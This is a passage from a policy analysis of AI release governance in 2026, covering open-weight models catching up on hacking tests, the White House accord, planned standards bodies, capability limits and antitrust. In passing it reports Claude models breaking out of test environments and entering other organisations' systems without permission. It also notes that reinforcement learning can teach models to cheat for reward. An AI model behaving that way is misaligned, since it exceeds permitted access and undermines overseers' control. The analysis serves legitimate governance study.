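Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version, K3, had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

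AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the announcement as coming amid growing fears about AI-powered hacking, but no outside body is known to have asked for the change. Moonshot made the decision itself, and it seems to have done the company little commercial harm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on one coding test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

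Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data as an alternative to withholding the model or releasing it in full. This can make a release less harmful while preserving most of its benefits, and it requires no one else's agreement. But people who have the weights can train the model further, perhaps on the removed material. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with substantially more training, shows how much further training can add. A test of K3 in July could not measure abilities that someone might add later in this way.

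### How soon open models caught up

The restrictions on Mythos kept its abilities out of general circulation for about five months. The table compares closed models with the first open models to perform similarly on the same test. Only the two Mythos models were restricted to vetted users.

| Test | Closed model | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building working exploits | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, weights by early September 2026 | About 5 months |
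| Three simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | About 5 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| An older simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |

The first row uses figures from Blanco, who reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the two models may differ more on other tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several tests. On that index, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, Fasano and colleagues were premature in writing that comparable models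 had "now arrived".

The second row rests on stronger evidence, because AISI tested both models itself, on networks with stronger defences than its older ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls Kimi the first open model to reach this level. Neither model completed the hardest of the three networks.

The last two rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned then that open developers might not be able to repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring, but Moonshot repeated it within the usual time.

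It is hard to say how much of the five months was due to Anthropic's restraint. Chinese developers needed time to build comparable models regardless. Anthropic was never going to publish the weights, but in April it could have sold access to everyone, with safeguards it considered inadequate. Restricting access prevented misuse through that route. It may also have slowed copying, since outsiders could not easily train their own models on Mythos Preview's answers. Both benefits mattered less after Z.AI and Moonshot published their weights.

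Price may also matter to attackers. In July AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, so few people can run it on their own machines. But Saxe expects criminals to rent out access to open models, just as they already trade in stolen passwords and malicious software.

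### What national control leaves unsolved

One norm that Bostrom and colleagues propose is deferring to existing institutions. American companies did this in 2026 when they followed their government, voluntarily or not. The government could coordinate developers inside the United States this way, but it had no control over Z.AI or Moonshot.

Suppose nine developers, five in one country and four in another, could each release a harmful model with a true value of −1. If each acts on its own estimate of that value, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 79%. If the first country introduces a review that is as reliable as a majority vote among its five developers, and all five obey it, the chance falls only to 51%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the second country. If the second country did the same, the chance would fall to about 5%. One government's review therefore helps,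 but most of the benefit depends on the other government acting too.

In the model, everyone wants the common good, but governments may also judge releases by a different standard, since export controls are meant to protect one country's security. When the American government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the announcement mentioned only US organisations, although Project Glasswing had been expanding to hospitals, power companies and other defenders in more than 15 countries. Flaws in widely used software endanger people everywhere, so keeping the best tool for finding them inside one country leaves the others less protected. Some sharing did continue, since AISI, a British government body, was able to test Mythos 5.

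Each government also has reason to fear that its own caution will help a competitor. Stratfor warned that the American limits could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell rival models. The Chinese government could make the same argument about its own limits. If both governments accept the argument, each will permit releases that it would rather nobody made.

Even at home, American officials have the most control over the releases that are easiest to undo. They could get Fable 5 suspended within days because it ran on servers its provider controlled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work against open models, but only at certain chokepoints. Stopping publication in advance would also be difficult. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), Supreme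 Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

Anthropic consulted its partners and the government about widening access, and Z.AI had vetted partners evaluate its model, but no rival appears to have had a vote on any of these releases. OpenAI came closest to deference when it limited GPT-5.6, but it deferred to a government that had just shown its power rather than to the judgement of other developers. Coverage was poor because American pressure did not extend to developers abroad, and leading developers reached their accord at the White House only in September. Timing varied most, since the executive order would let officials examine a model before even its first limited release, whereas the June withdrawal came after launch. Z.AI and Moonshot each left about two weeks between launching a model and publishing its weights, which was long enough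 for outsiders to test it, but no outsider could make either company wait longer.

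## Plans for shared standards and limits among leading developers, 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the leading American developers began to plan common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a standards body, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become. Under earlier norms, developers were mostly expected to consult others or think harder before a release. Each of the new plans could in principle become a procedure for deciding whether a company may go ahead. But in early December the standards body did not yet exist, the accord's first deadlines had not arrived, and the limits were only a proposal.

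### A standards body modelled on the brokers' regulator

The standards body grew out of private talks among the three companies. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. By 24 September the companies hoped to launch it at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

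Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The plan is known only from unnamed sources and follow-up reports, so the details may change.

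The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. American law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong, so an expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

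The AI companies would copy FINRA's functions without its legal backing. They had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. As of late September, they had not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Expulsion would be a weak penalty, because an expelled developer could keep selling its models and would no longer have to follow the rules. Certification might be more effective if large customers, insurers or government buyers required it, but people who download open weights have little reason to ask for it.

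The authority would amount to a joint decision procedure if its members promised to hold back any model that failed its tests. They would then have made the decision together in advance, and the most optimistic member could not reopen it alone. If the standard only required developers to run the tests and report the results, a developer would still decide whether to release a model that completed more of the agreed hacking tasks than the standard allows. The functions reported so far cover testing, reporting and certification, but not a power to refuse a release.

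The standard also depends on the rule for adopting it. If the three founders would let a model complete at most 5%, 10% and 20% of the hacking tasks, a majority vote would set the limit at 10%. If every member had to consent, the strictest limit they could agree on would be 20%, assuming the cautious members prefer a loose limit to none. Consensus would let the most permissive company choose the standard, much as it decides for everyone when there is no standard.

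Critics doubted that the industry should write its own rules. Stan notes that a week earlier Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised it. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union had called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down. He also asked for national and international standards, and a body founded by three American companies would meet only a small part of that request.

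### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns AI in general, for which "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears in later reports as SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

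The accord followed a series of incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links its wording to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents help explain why the accord is mostly about keeping models under control, and why none of its four commitments concerns whether to release a model or withhold it.

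The signatories left the dates open in September but agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the agreed dates, and the table matches them to the four commitments.

| Commitment | Date | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | None stated; each company runs its own controls |
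| An internal team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 | None stated |
| An outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work | None stated; the auditor assesses the controls |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports | First compliance review by 31 January 2027, as an aim | None stated, though a board may already have such power |

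The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as promising "minimum internal standards for internal controls". These are due in January, but the six companies could meet that deadline with six different documents rather than a shared standard. According to the same report, the companies made a weaker promise about board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by the end of January.

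The accord's signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This statement points away from joint decisions. It is a reasonable principle for preventing accidents, but the unilateralist's curse arises even when every company takes full responsibility for its own decision. The signatories also promised to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, which is more promising because it could eventually produce a shared rule on release.

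Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both described it as a start, but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely finished, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The text leaves room for later laws. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the path towards self-regulation but noted that questions remained. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

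To follow up, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and it started work later that month. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents. It can press the companies in meetings, as it did over the deadlines in December, but the pledges are still voluntary. Early access for officials under the June executive order is also voluntary, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

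Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. xAI and Nvidia signed without being Forum members, so the accord covers two companies that the Forum's information-sharing agreement does not. No foreign developer signed, and Moonshot had made none of these commitments when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, five weeks after the ceremony.

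### Could an auditor or a board committee stop a release?

An auditor under the accord cannot stop a release, even with an unfavourable report. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could have working controls and a favourable report but still have a model that most of its competitors think too dangerous to publish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that when an evaluator finds a serious flaw, the developer should decide whether the flaw calls for more tests, repairs or limits on release.

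Desai's main complaint is that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence means. A developer could keep its promise by giving a demanding evaluator full access, or by hiring the firm that helped design its controls and agreeing on a narrow set of questions. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter requirements, but the gap is plain from the accord's wording. The planned standards authority could fill it by certifying auditors, but the authority would be the audited companies' own organisation, so outsiders would want some say in the criteria.

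A board committee is potentially more powerful. Directors can ordinarily overrule a company's managers, and the accord requires the committee to ensure that the company deals with the problems the committee hears about. A determined committee could insist on repairs before a launch. But the accord does not require the committee's approval for a release, and directors answer to their own company. A committee's refusal would add a second judgment within the company but would not involve other developers.

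Such a second opinion could still help a great deal. In the standard example, five developers could each release a model with a true value of −1. If each company goes ahead only when its managers and its board committee both judge the release beneficial, and the committee's errors are independent of the managers', each company wrongly releases about 2.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one harmful release falls from 58% to 12%. The second check would rarely keep a beneficial model from being released, because at V\* = +1 at least one of the five companies would still release it more than 99% of the time.

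In practice, a committee learns most of what it knows from the managers it oversees. If the committee's errors and the managers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a harmful release is about 28%, which is less than half the original figure but more than twice the figure for a fully independent committee. An outside auditor might therefore help most by giving directors evidence that did not come from management, provided the directors could act on it before launch.

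### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a proposal much closer to a joint rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control.

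Unlike publication norms, a limit of this kind would apply to making a model as well as releasing it. A developer that stops at the limit has no weights to leak or sell, and its successors cannot reverse the decision simply by publishing a file. The limit would also address the danger of a company losing control of its own unreleased systems, which withholding a model from the public does not prevent.

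A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, the score for how badly a model predicts text that Connor Leahy had used in 2019 to compare a replica with GPT-2. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability that the model assigns to each word that actually comes next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

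perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the last three words of a sentence. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gives each of the three words a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and perfect prediction would score 1. Because lower scores mean better prediction, a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity, and no model could score below it until its developer had shown that the safeguards were good enough.

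The measure takes little computation and applies to any language model, whatever its intended use. It also changes gradually, so a developer could see a limit coming and prepare for it. With a set of test questions, models often go from failing most of them to answering nearly all of them within a year or so.

The connection between perplexity and surpassing people is less clear. Few jobs require guessing the exact next word, and a model may do this better than any person while still being worse than people at running a business or planning an experiment. The companies would have to decide by other means which score corresponds to a dangerous degree of superiority. They would also have to agree on the test passages, keep them out of the training data, and correct for differences in how their models divide text into units.

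### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for the proposed measure, perplexity, and offered to collaborate, but argued against relying on it. He wrote that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

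In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward, such as writing code that passes a test. A model can become much better at long tasks this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity might therefore differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker, but a limit on perplexity would treat them alike.

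The measure is easy to game because a developer near the limit would want its model to look worse. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 80%, its perplexity on that word is 1.25. The developer could spread the model's probabilities more evenly, so that the correct word gets 50% and the perplexity rises to 2. If the correct word still ranks first, a user who always takes the model's top-ranked word would notice no difference. Inspectors could look for such tricks, but they would need access to the model, not just a published score.

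The worry is that developers would shift their effort to reinforcement learning if the limit counted better text prediction against them but not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning sometimes teaches a model to earn its reward by cheating, so this shift could make models harder to control and increase the danger the limit was meant to reduce, even though companies were complying with it.

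Kaplan's figures also count against the obvious alternative measure, the amount of computing power used in training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models every year. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

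These objections seem strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but they are weaker against the idea of a limit. Companies could combine several measures, such as text prediction, long practical tasks and tests for specific dangers, and apply the limit when a model reached the threshold on any of them. The limit would be harder to game, but there would be more disagreements about where to set each threshold. Like Altman and Brockman, Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, because any measure will suit some companies' methods better than others'.

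Publishing the figures was useful in itself, because competitors usually keep such information private. Two leading rivals also argued in public, within a week, about the terms of a common limit. The Forum's exchanges on attacks and flaws do not appear to have included this kind of collective deliberation about a rule.

Who judges whether safeguards are adequate would matter even more than which measure they use. If each company judged its own safeguards, the unilateralist's curse would recur, because the most optimistic company would pass the limit first and the others would then be under pressure to follow. Requiring approval from a panel drawn from several companies, or from an outside body, would make the limit a fully joint decision procedure. Commercial interests would complicate the panel's work, because halting the leader would give its competitors time to catch up.

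Developers outside the agreement would catch up. In 2026, open models took about five months to match restricted ones on hacking tests. If the American companies alone stopped at a limit, others would probably reach it some months later, perhaps more slowly if they had been learning from American models. The pause would give defenders useful time but would not stop others from developing the ability.

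### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is among the most suspect kinds. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

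On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing development as evidence of the alleged agreement. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. But a signed commitment to delay certain models would give future plaintiffs direct evidence of one, which the current plaintiffs have to infer from public statements.

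Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety without that risk. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. They may have meant different kinds of work, since existing law makes it much easier for companies to share attack data or improve their tests than to agree on a pause.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which discussions are acceptable, and courts could still punish abuse. A broad exemption might also protect an agreement to keep prices high or shut out smaller developers. However, guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who could still sue over conduct that a regulator had approved.

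An antitrust enforcer has a central role in the administration's own talks. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, as a leader of the Super Intelligence Force. The commission seems unlikely to challenge commitments that its chairman helped to negotiate. That gives the companies some reassurance about the December deadlines, but subscribers or state governments could still sue over a stricter agreement. FINRA is better protected, because courts have sometimes held that federal supervision of the securities industry displaces antitrust law. The AI companies' standards authority would lack that supervision because the federal plan collapsed, so it has lost a possible defence against antitrust suits as well as a means of enforcement.

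The legal danger grows with what the companies promise one another:

| Agreement | What it does to a release | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same tests | Each developer learns more but decides alone | Usually low, if the tests are not a means of excluding competitors |
| Release only after meeting a common safety standard | The standard can block a developer that would have gone ahead | Higher, and dependent on how necessary and fair the standard is |
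| Release nothing above a certain ability for a fixed time | All the parties hold back, whatever each thinks of its own model | Highest, because it directly limits what competitors offer |

Agreement on tests is therefore the easiest to reach, but it does the least to reduce the unilateralist's curse. With the better shared tests in the earlier example, the chance of a harmful release is still about 33% when five developers each decide alone. If the five instead agree to be bound by a single test of the same accuracy, the chance falls to about 8%, the test's error rate. The binding test would also block a good release (V\* = +1) about 8% of the time, and all five developers would miss any danger it failed to detect. The companies would need a way to appeal the result and revise the test.

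### The four questions applied to the three plans

The table applies the four questions to each plan as its authors or reporters described it by early December 2026. The last row gives each plan's status.

| Question | Standards authority | White House accord | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a developer consult others? | On standards, but not necessarily on a particular release | An outside auditor, about its controls | Probably, since it would have to show its safeguards |
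| Would it defer or share the decision? | Only if members must hold back a model that fails | No | Yes, if somebody else judges the safeguards |
| Whom would it cover? | Three founders | Six signatories, without Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer | Whichever laboratories agree |
| Would it act in time? | Yes, where tests come before release | Uncertain, because audits have no completion date | Yes, because the limits would come before release |
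| Is it in force? | No; launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Signed, but the dated steps fall due on 31 December and 31 January | No; a proposal without an agreed measure |

Meeting the accord's deadlines will not show that a company has deferred to a common standard, because it can hire an auditor and convene a committee without changing any release. Better evidence would be a developer withholding a model that it had judged safe but that failed the standard. Outsiders could recognise such a case only if the developer published both its own assessment and the result of the common test, and none of the three plans is known to require this.

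## Why the norms rarely produced joint decisions

The table compares the seven cases on the four questions. It includes only deference that outsiders can see, so it would leave out a case where a company quietly shelved a model at a rival's request.

| Case | Did developers or authors consult others? | Did they defer or share the decision? | Whom did it cover? | Did it act before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
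| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | In part: the Grover team's delay and Leahy's change of mind | OpenAI; everyone else was free to publish | Yes, at each stage |
| NeurIPS, from 2020 | Yes, on flagged papers | Authors met conditions in order to get published | Everyone who submitted a paper | Often not, because preprints came first |
| Partnership on AI, 2021 and 2023 | Yes, mostly in general terms | No known case | Nearly everyone, without obligation | Yes for early internal review, usually not for the separate panel |
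| Stanford review board, 2022 | Planned, for research access | No; nobody set it up | Developers that volunteered | Planned, for research access |
| Information sharing and flaw disclosure, 2023 to 2026 | Yes, about attacks and flaws | No known case over a model, though finders of flaws delay publication | Six companies, and any willing finder or developer | It can |
| Restricted releases, 2026 | Yes, with partners and the government | OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6, under government pressure | Developers within reach of the American government | Sometimes |
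| Shared standards and limits, 2026 | Planned | Only if somebody else judges the tests or safeguards | Mainly a few American companies | Planned for standards and limits, unclear for the accord |

People consulted one another in nearly every case, but hardly anyone gave up a release because the others opposed it. There are at least seven plausible reasons, and most cases fit several of them. A good explanation should also account for the exceptions, such as the researchers who wait 90 days before disclosing security flaws, the biologists who suspended their experiments in 1974, and Anthropic, which withdrew two models in June 2026.

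### Norms with other aims

The simplest explanation is that most of the norms' designers weren't seeking joint decisions on releases. NeurIPS wanted authors to reflect, the Frontier Model Forum's founders wanted to exchange warnings, and the White House accord is mainly about keeping models under control.

Lack of interest doesn't fully explain why joint decisions were rare, because some people did want them. Rowan Zellers suggested that reviewers vote on whether to publish a model's weights, the Partnership on AI proposed a panel that could lead a journal to withhold a paper, and the Stanford group objected to developers setting their release policies independently. None of these ideas became a working procedure for deciding on releases.

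Twenty companies have joined the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below a threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, so the one with the most permissive threshold can still release first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only 12 companies that had published the safety policy they promised. As of November 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had done so, although one of them, Z.AI, later co-wrote a framework for open-weight models.

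The other obstacles may also have kept the aims modest, because people who expect a company to refuse a binding rule may never propose one. The Partnership on AI took money from companies whose releases it hoped to influence, and the Forum gets its money from its members.

### No power to refuse a release

None of the bodies in the first five cases could stop a developer from releasing a model. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concluded that AI laboratories did not have to justify their safety decisions in any forum.

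Two months later the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that it wanted to keep available. Anthropic faced much the same rivals and commercial pressures before and after the order, so this is the closest thing in the record to a test of authority's effect. The order changed the outcome within days, but Anthropic was obeying one government, not taking part in a joint decision.

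Delaying publication doesn't always require legal power, since the American biosecurity board could only give advice and still persuaded two journals to delay the bird flu papers. But the researchers relied partly on government money and wanted the credit of publishing in those journals, and an AI company needs neither.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, companies that regulate themselves without outside help have only reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies to rely on. Voluntary groups can be good at agreeing on common technical methods, which regulators find hard to prescribe when companies' systems differ. But a company's proof that it followed the rules means little unless a trusted party can check it. The study deliberately leaves out industry groups that set up independent auditors, so its conclusion doesn't rule out the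 planned standards authority.

### Five companies that vote and three that don't

Developers outside a group can release a model whatever its members decide. A variation on the standard example shows how much this matters. Suppose that eight developers, not five, could each release a harmful model with a true value of −1. Each still has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. If all eight act on their own estimates, the chance that at least one releases the model is

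1 − 0.841^8 = 75%.

Now suppose that five of them hold a majority vote and obey it. The vote wrongly approves the release 3.1% of the time. The other three still decide alone, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^3, or 40.4%. The model stays unreleased only if the vote goes against it and all three outsiders hold back, so the chance of a mistaken release is

1 − (0.969 × 0.596) = 42%.

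If all eight obeyed a majority vote, with a tie counting as a refusal, the chance of release would be 0.4%. With only five members, it is 42%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the three outsiders. The chance would still be 40% if the members refused every release, so a better voting procedure would hardly help. Persuading two of the outsiders to join would cut it to 17%.

The risk is higher still if the outsiders are more optimistic than the members. If their estimates are too high by 0.5 on average, the chance of a mistaken release is 68% with the five-member vote and 86% without it.

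This explanation fits the GPT-2 case, in which two students published a comparable model. It also fits the restrictions of 2026, which lost much of their effect when Chinese developers released open models. But it doesn't explain why the insiders failed to agree among themselves, even though cutting the risk from 75% to 42% is well worth doing. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI could have mattered in the months before open models matched the hacking ability of the two companies' models in 2026, but they are not known to have made one.

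In a 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider a related problem in which five nations can each carry out a project that would affect the whole world. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding the fifth would be fairer, since it makes no sacrifice, and might encourage others to comply. A developer determined to publish its model weights would lose little by being excluded unless membership brought something else it wanted, such as customers or warnings about flaws.

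### The reward for acting alone

A company that leaves such a group keeps all the revenue from its releases, while everyone shares the added risk. If one of the five voting developers in the example acts alone, the chance of a mistaken release rises from 42% to 51%. That increase may look small to a company about to launch an important product, but if every member reasons this way, the group dissolves.

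*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one careless developer could damage the whole AI industry, yet each developer has a strong incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the harm. Economists call this a free-rider problem. The paper argues for compulsory insurance, with the insurer overseeing all developers. The insurer could charge careless developers more, which a voluntary agreement cannot do.

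The best-documented example of this pressure is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development if its safeguards were not ready for a model's abilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under it. Jared Kaplan said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

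Both men know how Anthropic made the decision, but companies also find it convenient to blame competitors. Only two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy did not require it to. Competition had led the company to give up a binding promise. It was still willing to forgo some sales when it judged a model too dangerous, but it wanted to remain free to make that decision itself.

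Commercial rivalry does little to explain why the students who replicated GPT-2 and most academic authors at NeurIPS did not reach joint decisions either. The students had no product to sell. Both groups could gain credit by publishing first, but that is a weaker incentive than billions of dollars in revenue.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

A voluntary agreement on releases would work only if companies kept to it, and researchers have begun to measure how well they keep other promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently,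 agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The paper gives this average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it describes. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with good but secret security would also score zero.

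Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the others. Membership may have raised their scores, but the six members are also among the largest and most closely watched developers. Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed earlier scored higher, but this appears to reflect the same gap between members and non-members, since six of the seven earliest signatories were Forum members and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%.

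All 16 companies met the indicator for belonging to a forum for exchanging information, because all belonged to a government consortium. But only nine showed evidence of sharing information with other companies, and only two showed evidence of sharing it with governments. None of the eight commitments required a company to let others decide on a release, so even a perfect score would not have been evidence that a company did so.

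In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every surviving public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, which set out how the developers will decide whether a model is too dangerous. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts of the revisions did not identify 64% of the changes that mattered. The figure falls to 30% if vague mentions count.

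The companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakened or removed commitments but only 52% of the strengthened ones. This difference suggests that companies were presenting themselves favourably. If the people writing the summaries had just been unaware of some of their colleagues' changes, they should have missed improvements as often as retreats. The figures depend on some debatable choices. Zhu counted a commitment that had become both stronger and weaker as weaker, and a model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked many of the results, but no second person coded them independently.

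Disclosing policy changes doesn't stop companies from making them. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each recent revision of its policy, including the one that dropped the promise to pause. Competitors could at least see that change. When a company weakens a promise without saying so, the others may keep holding back because they think it is too.

Some companies interpret their rules loosely instead of changing them. Gallagher reports that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a dispute over when Google should report. The company published its safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after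 releasing the model, despite a promise to report publicly on its models' risks. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which monitors companies for such lapses, so these examples don't show how often companies keep their word.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work over the long term. Research so far shows that compliance is uneven and that companies can rewrite their own rules. Companies have not yet had a rule that only the group could change, so there is no evidence on whether they would follow one.

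### Disagreement about the danger

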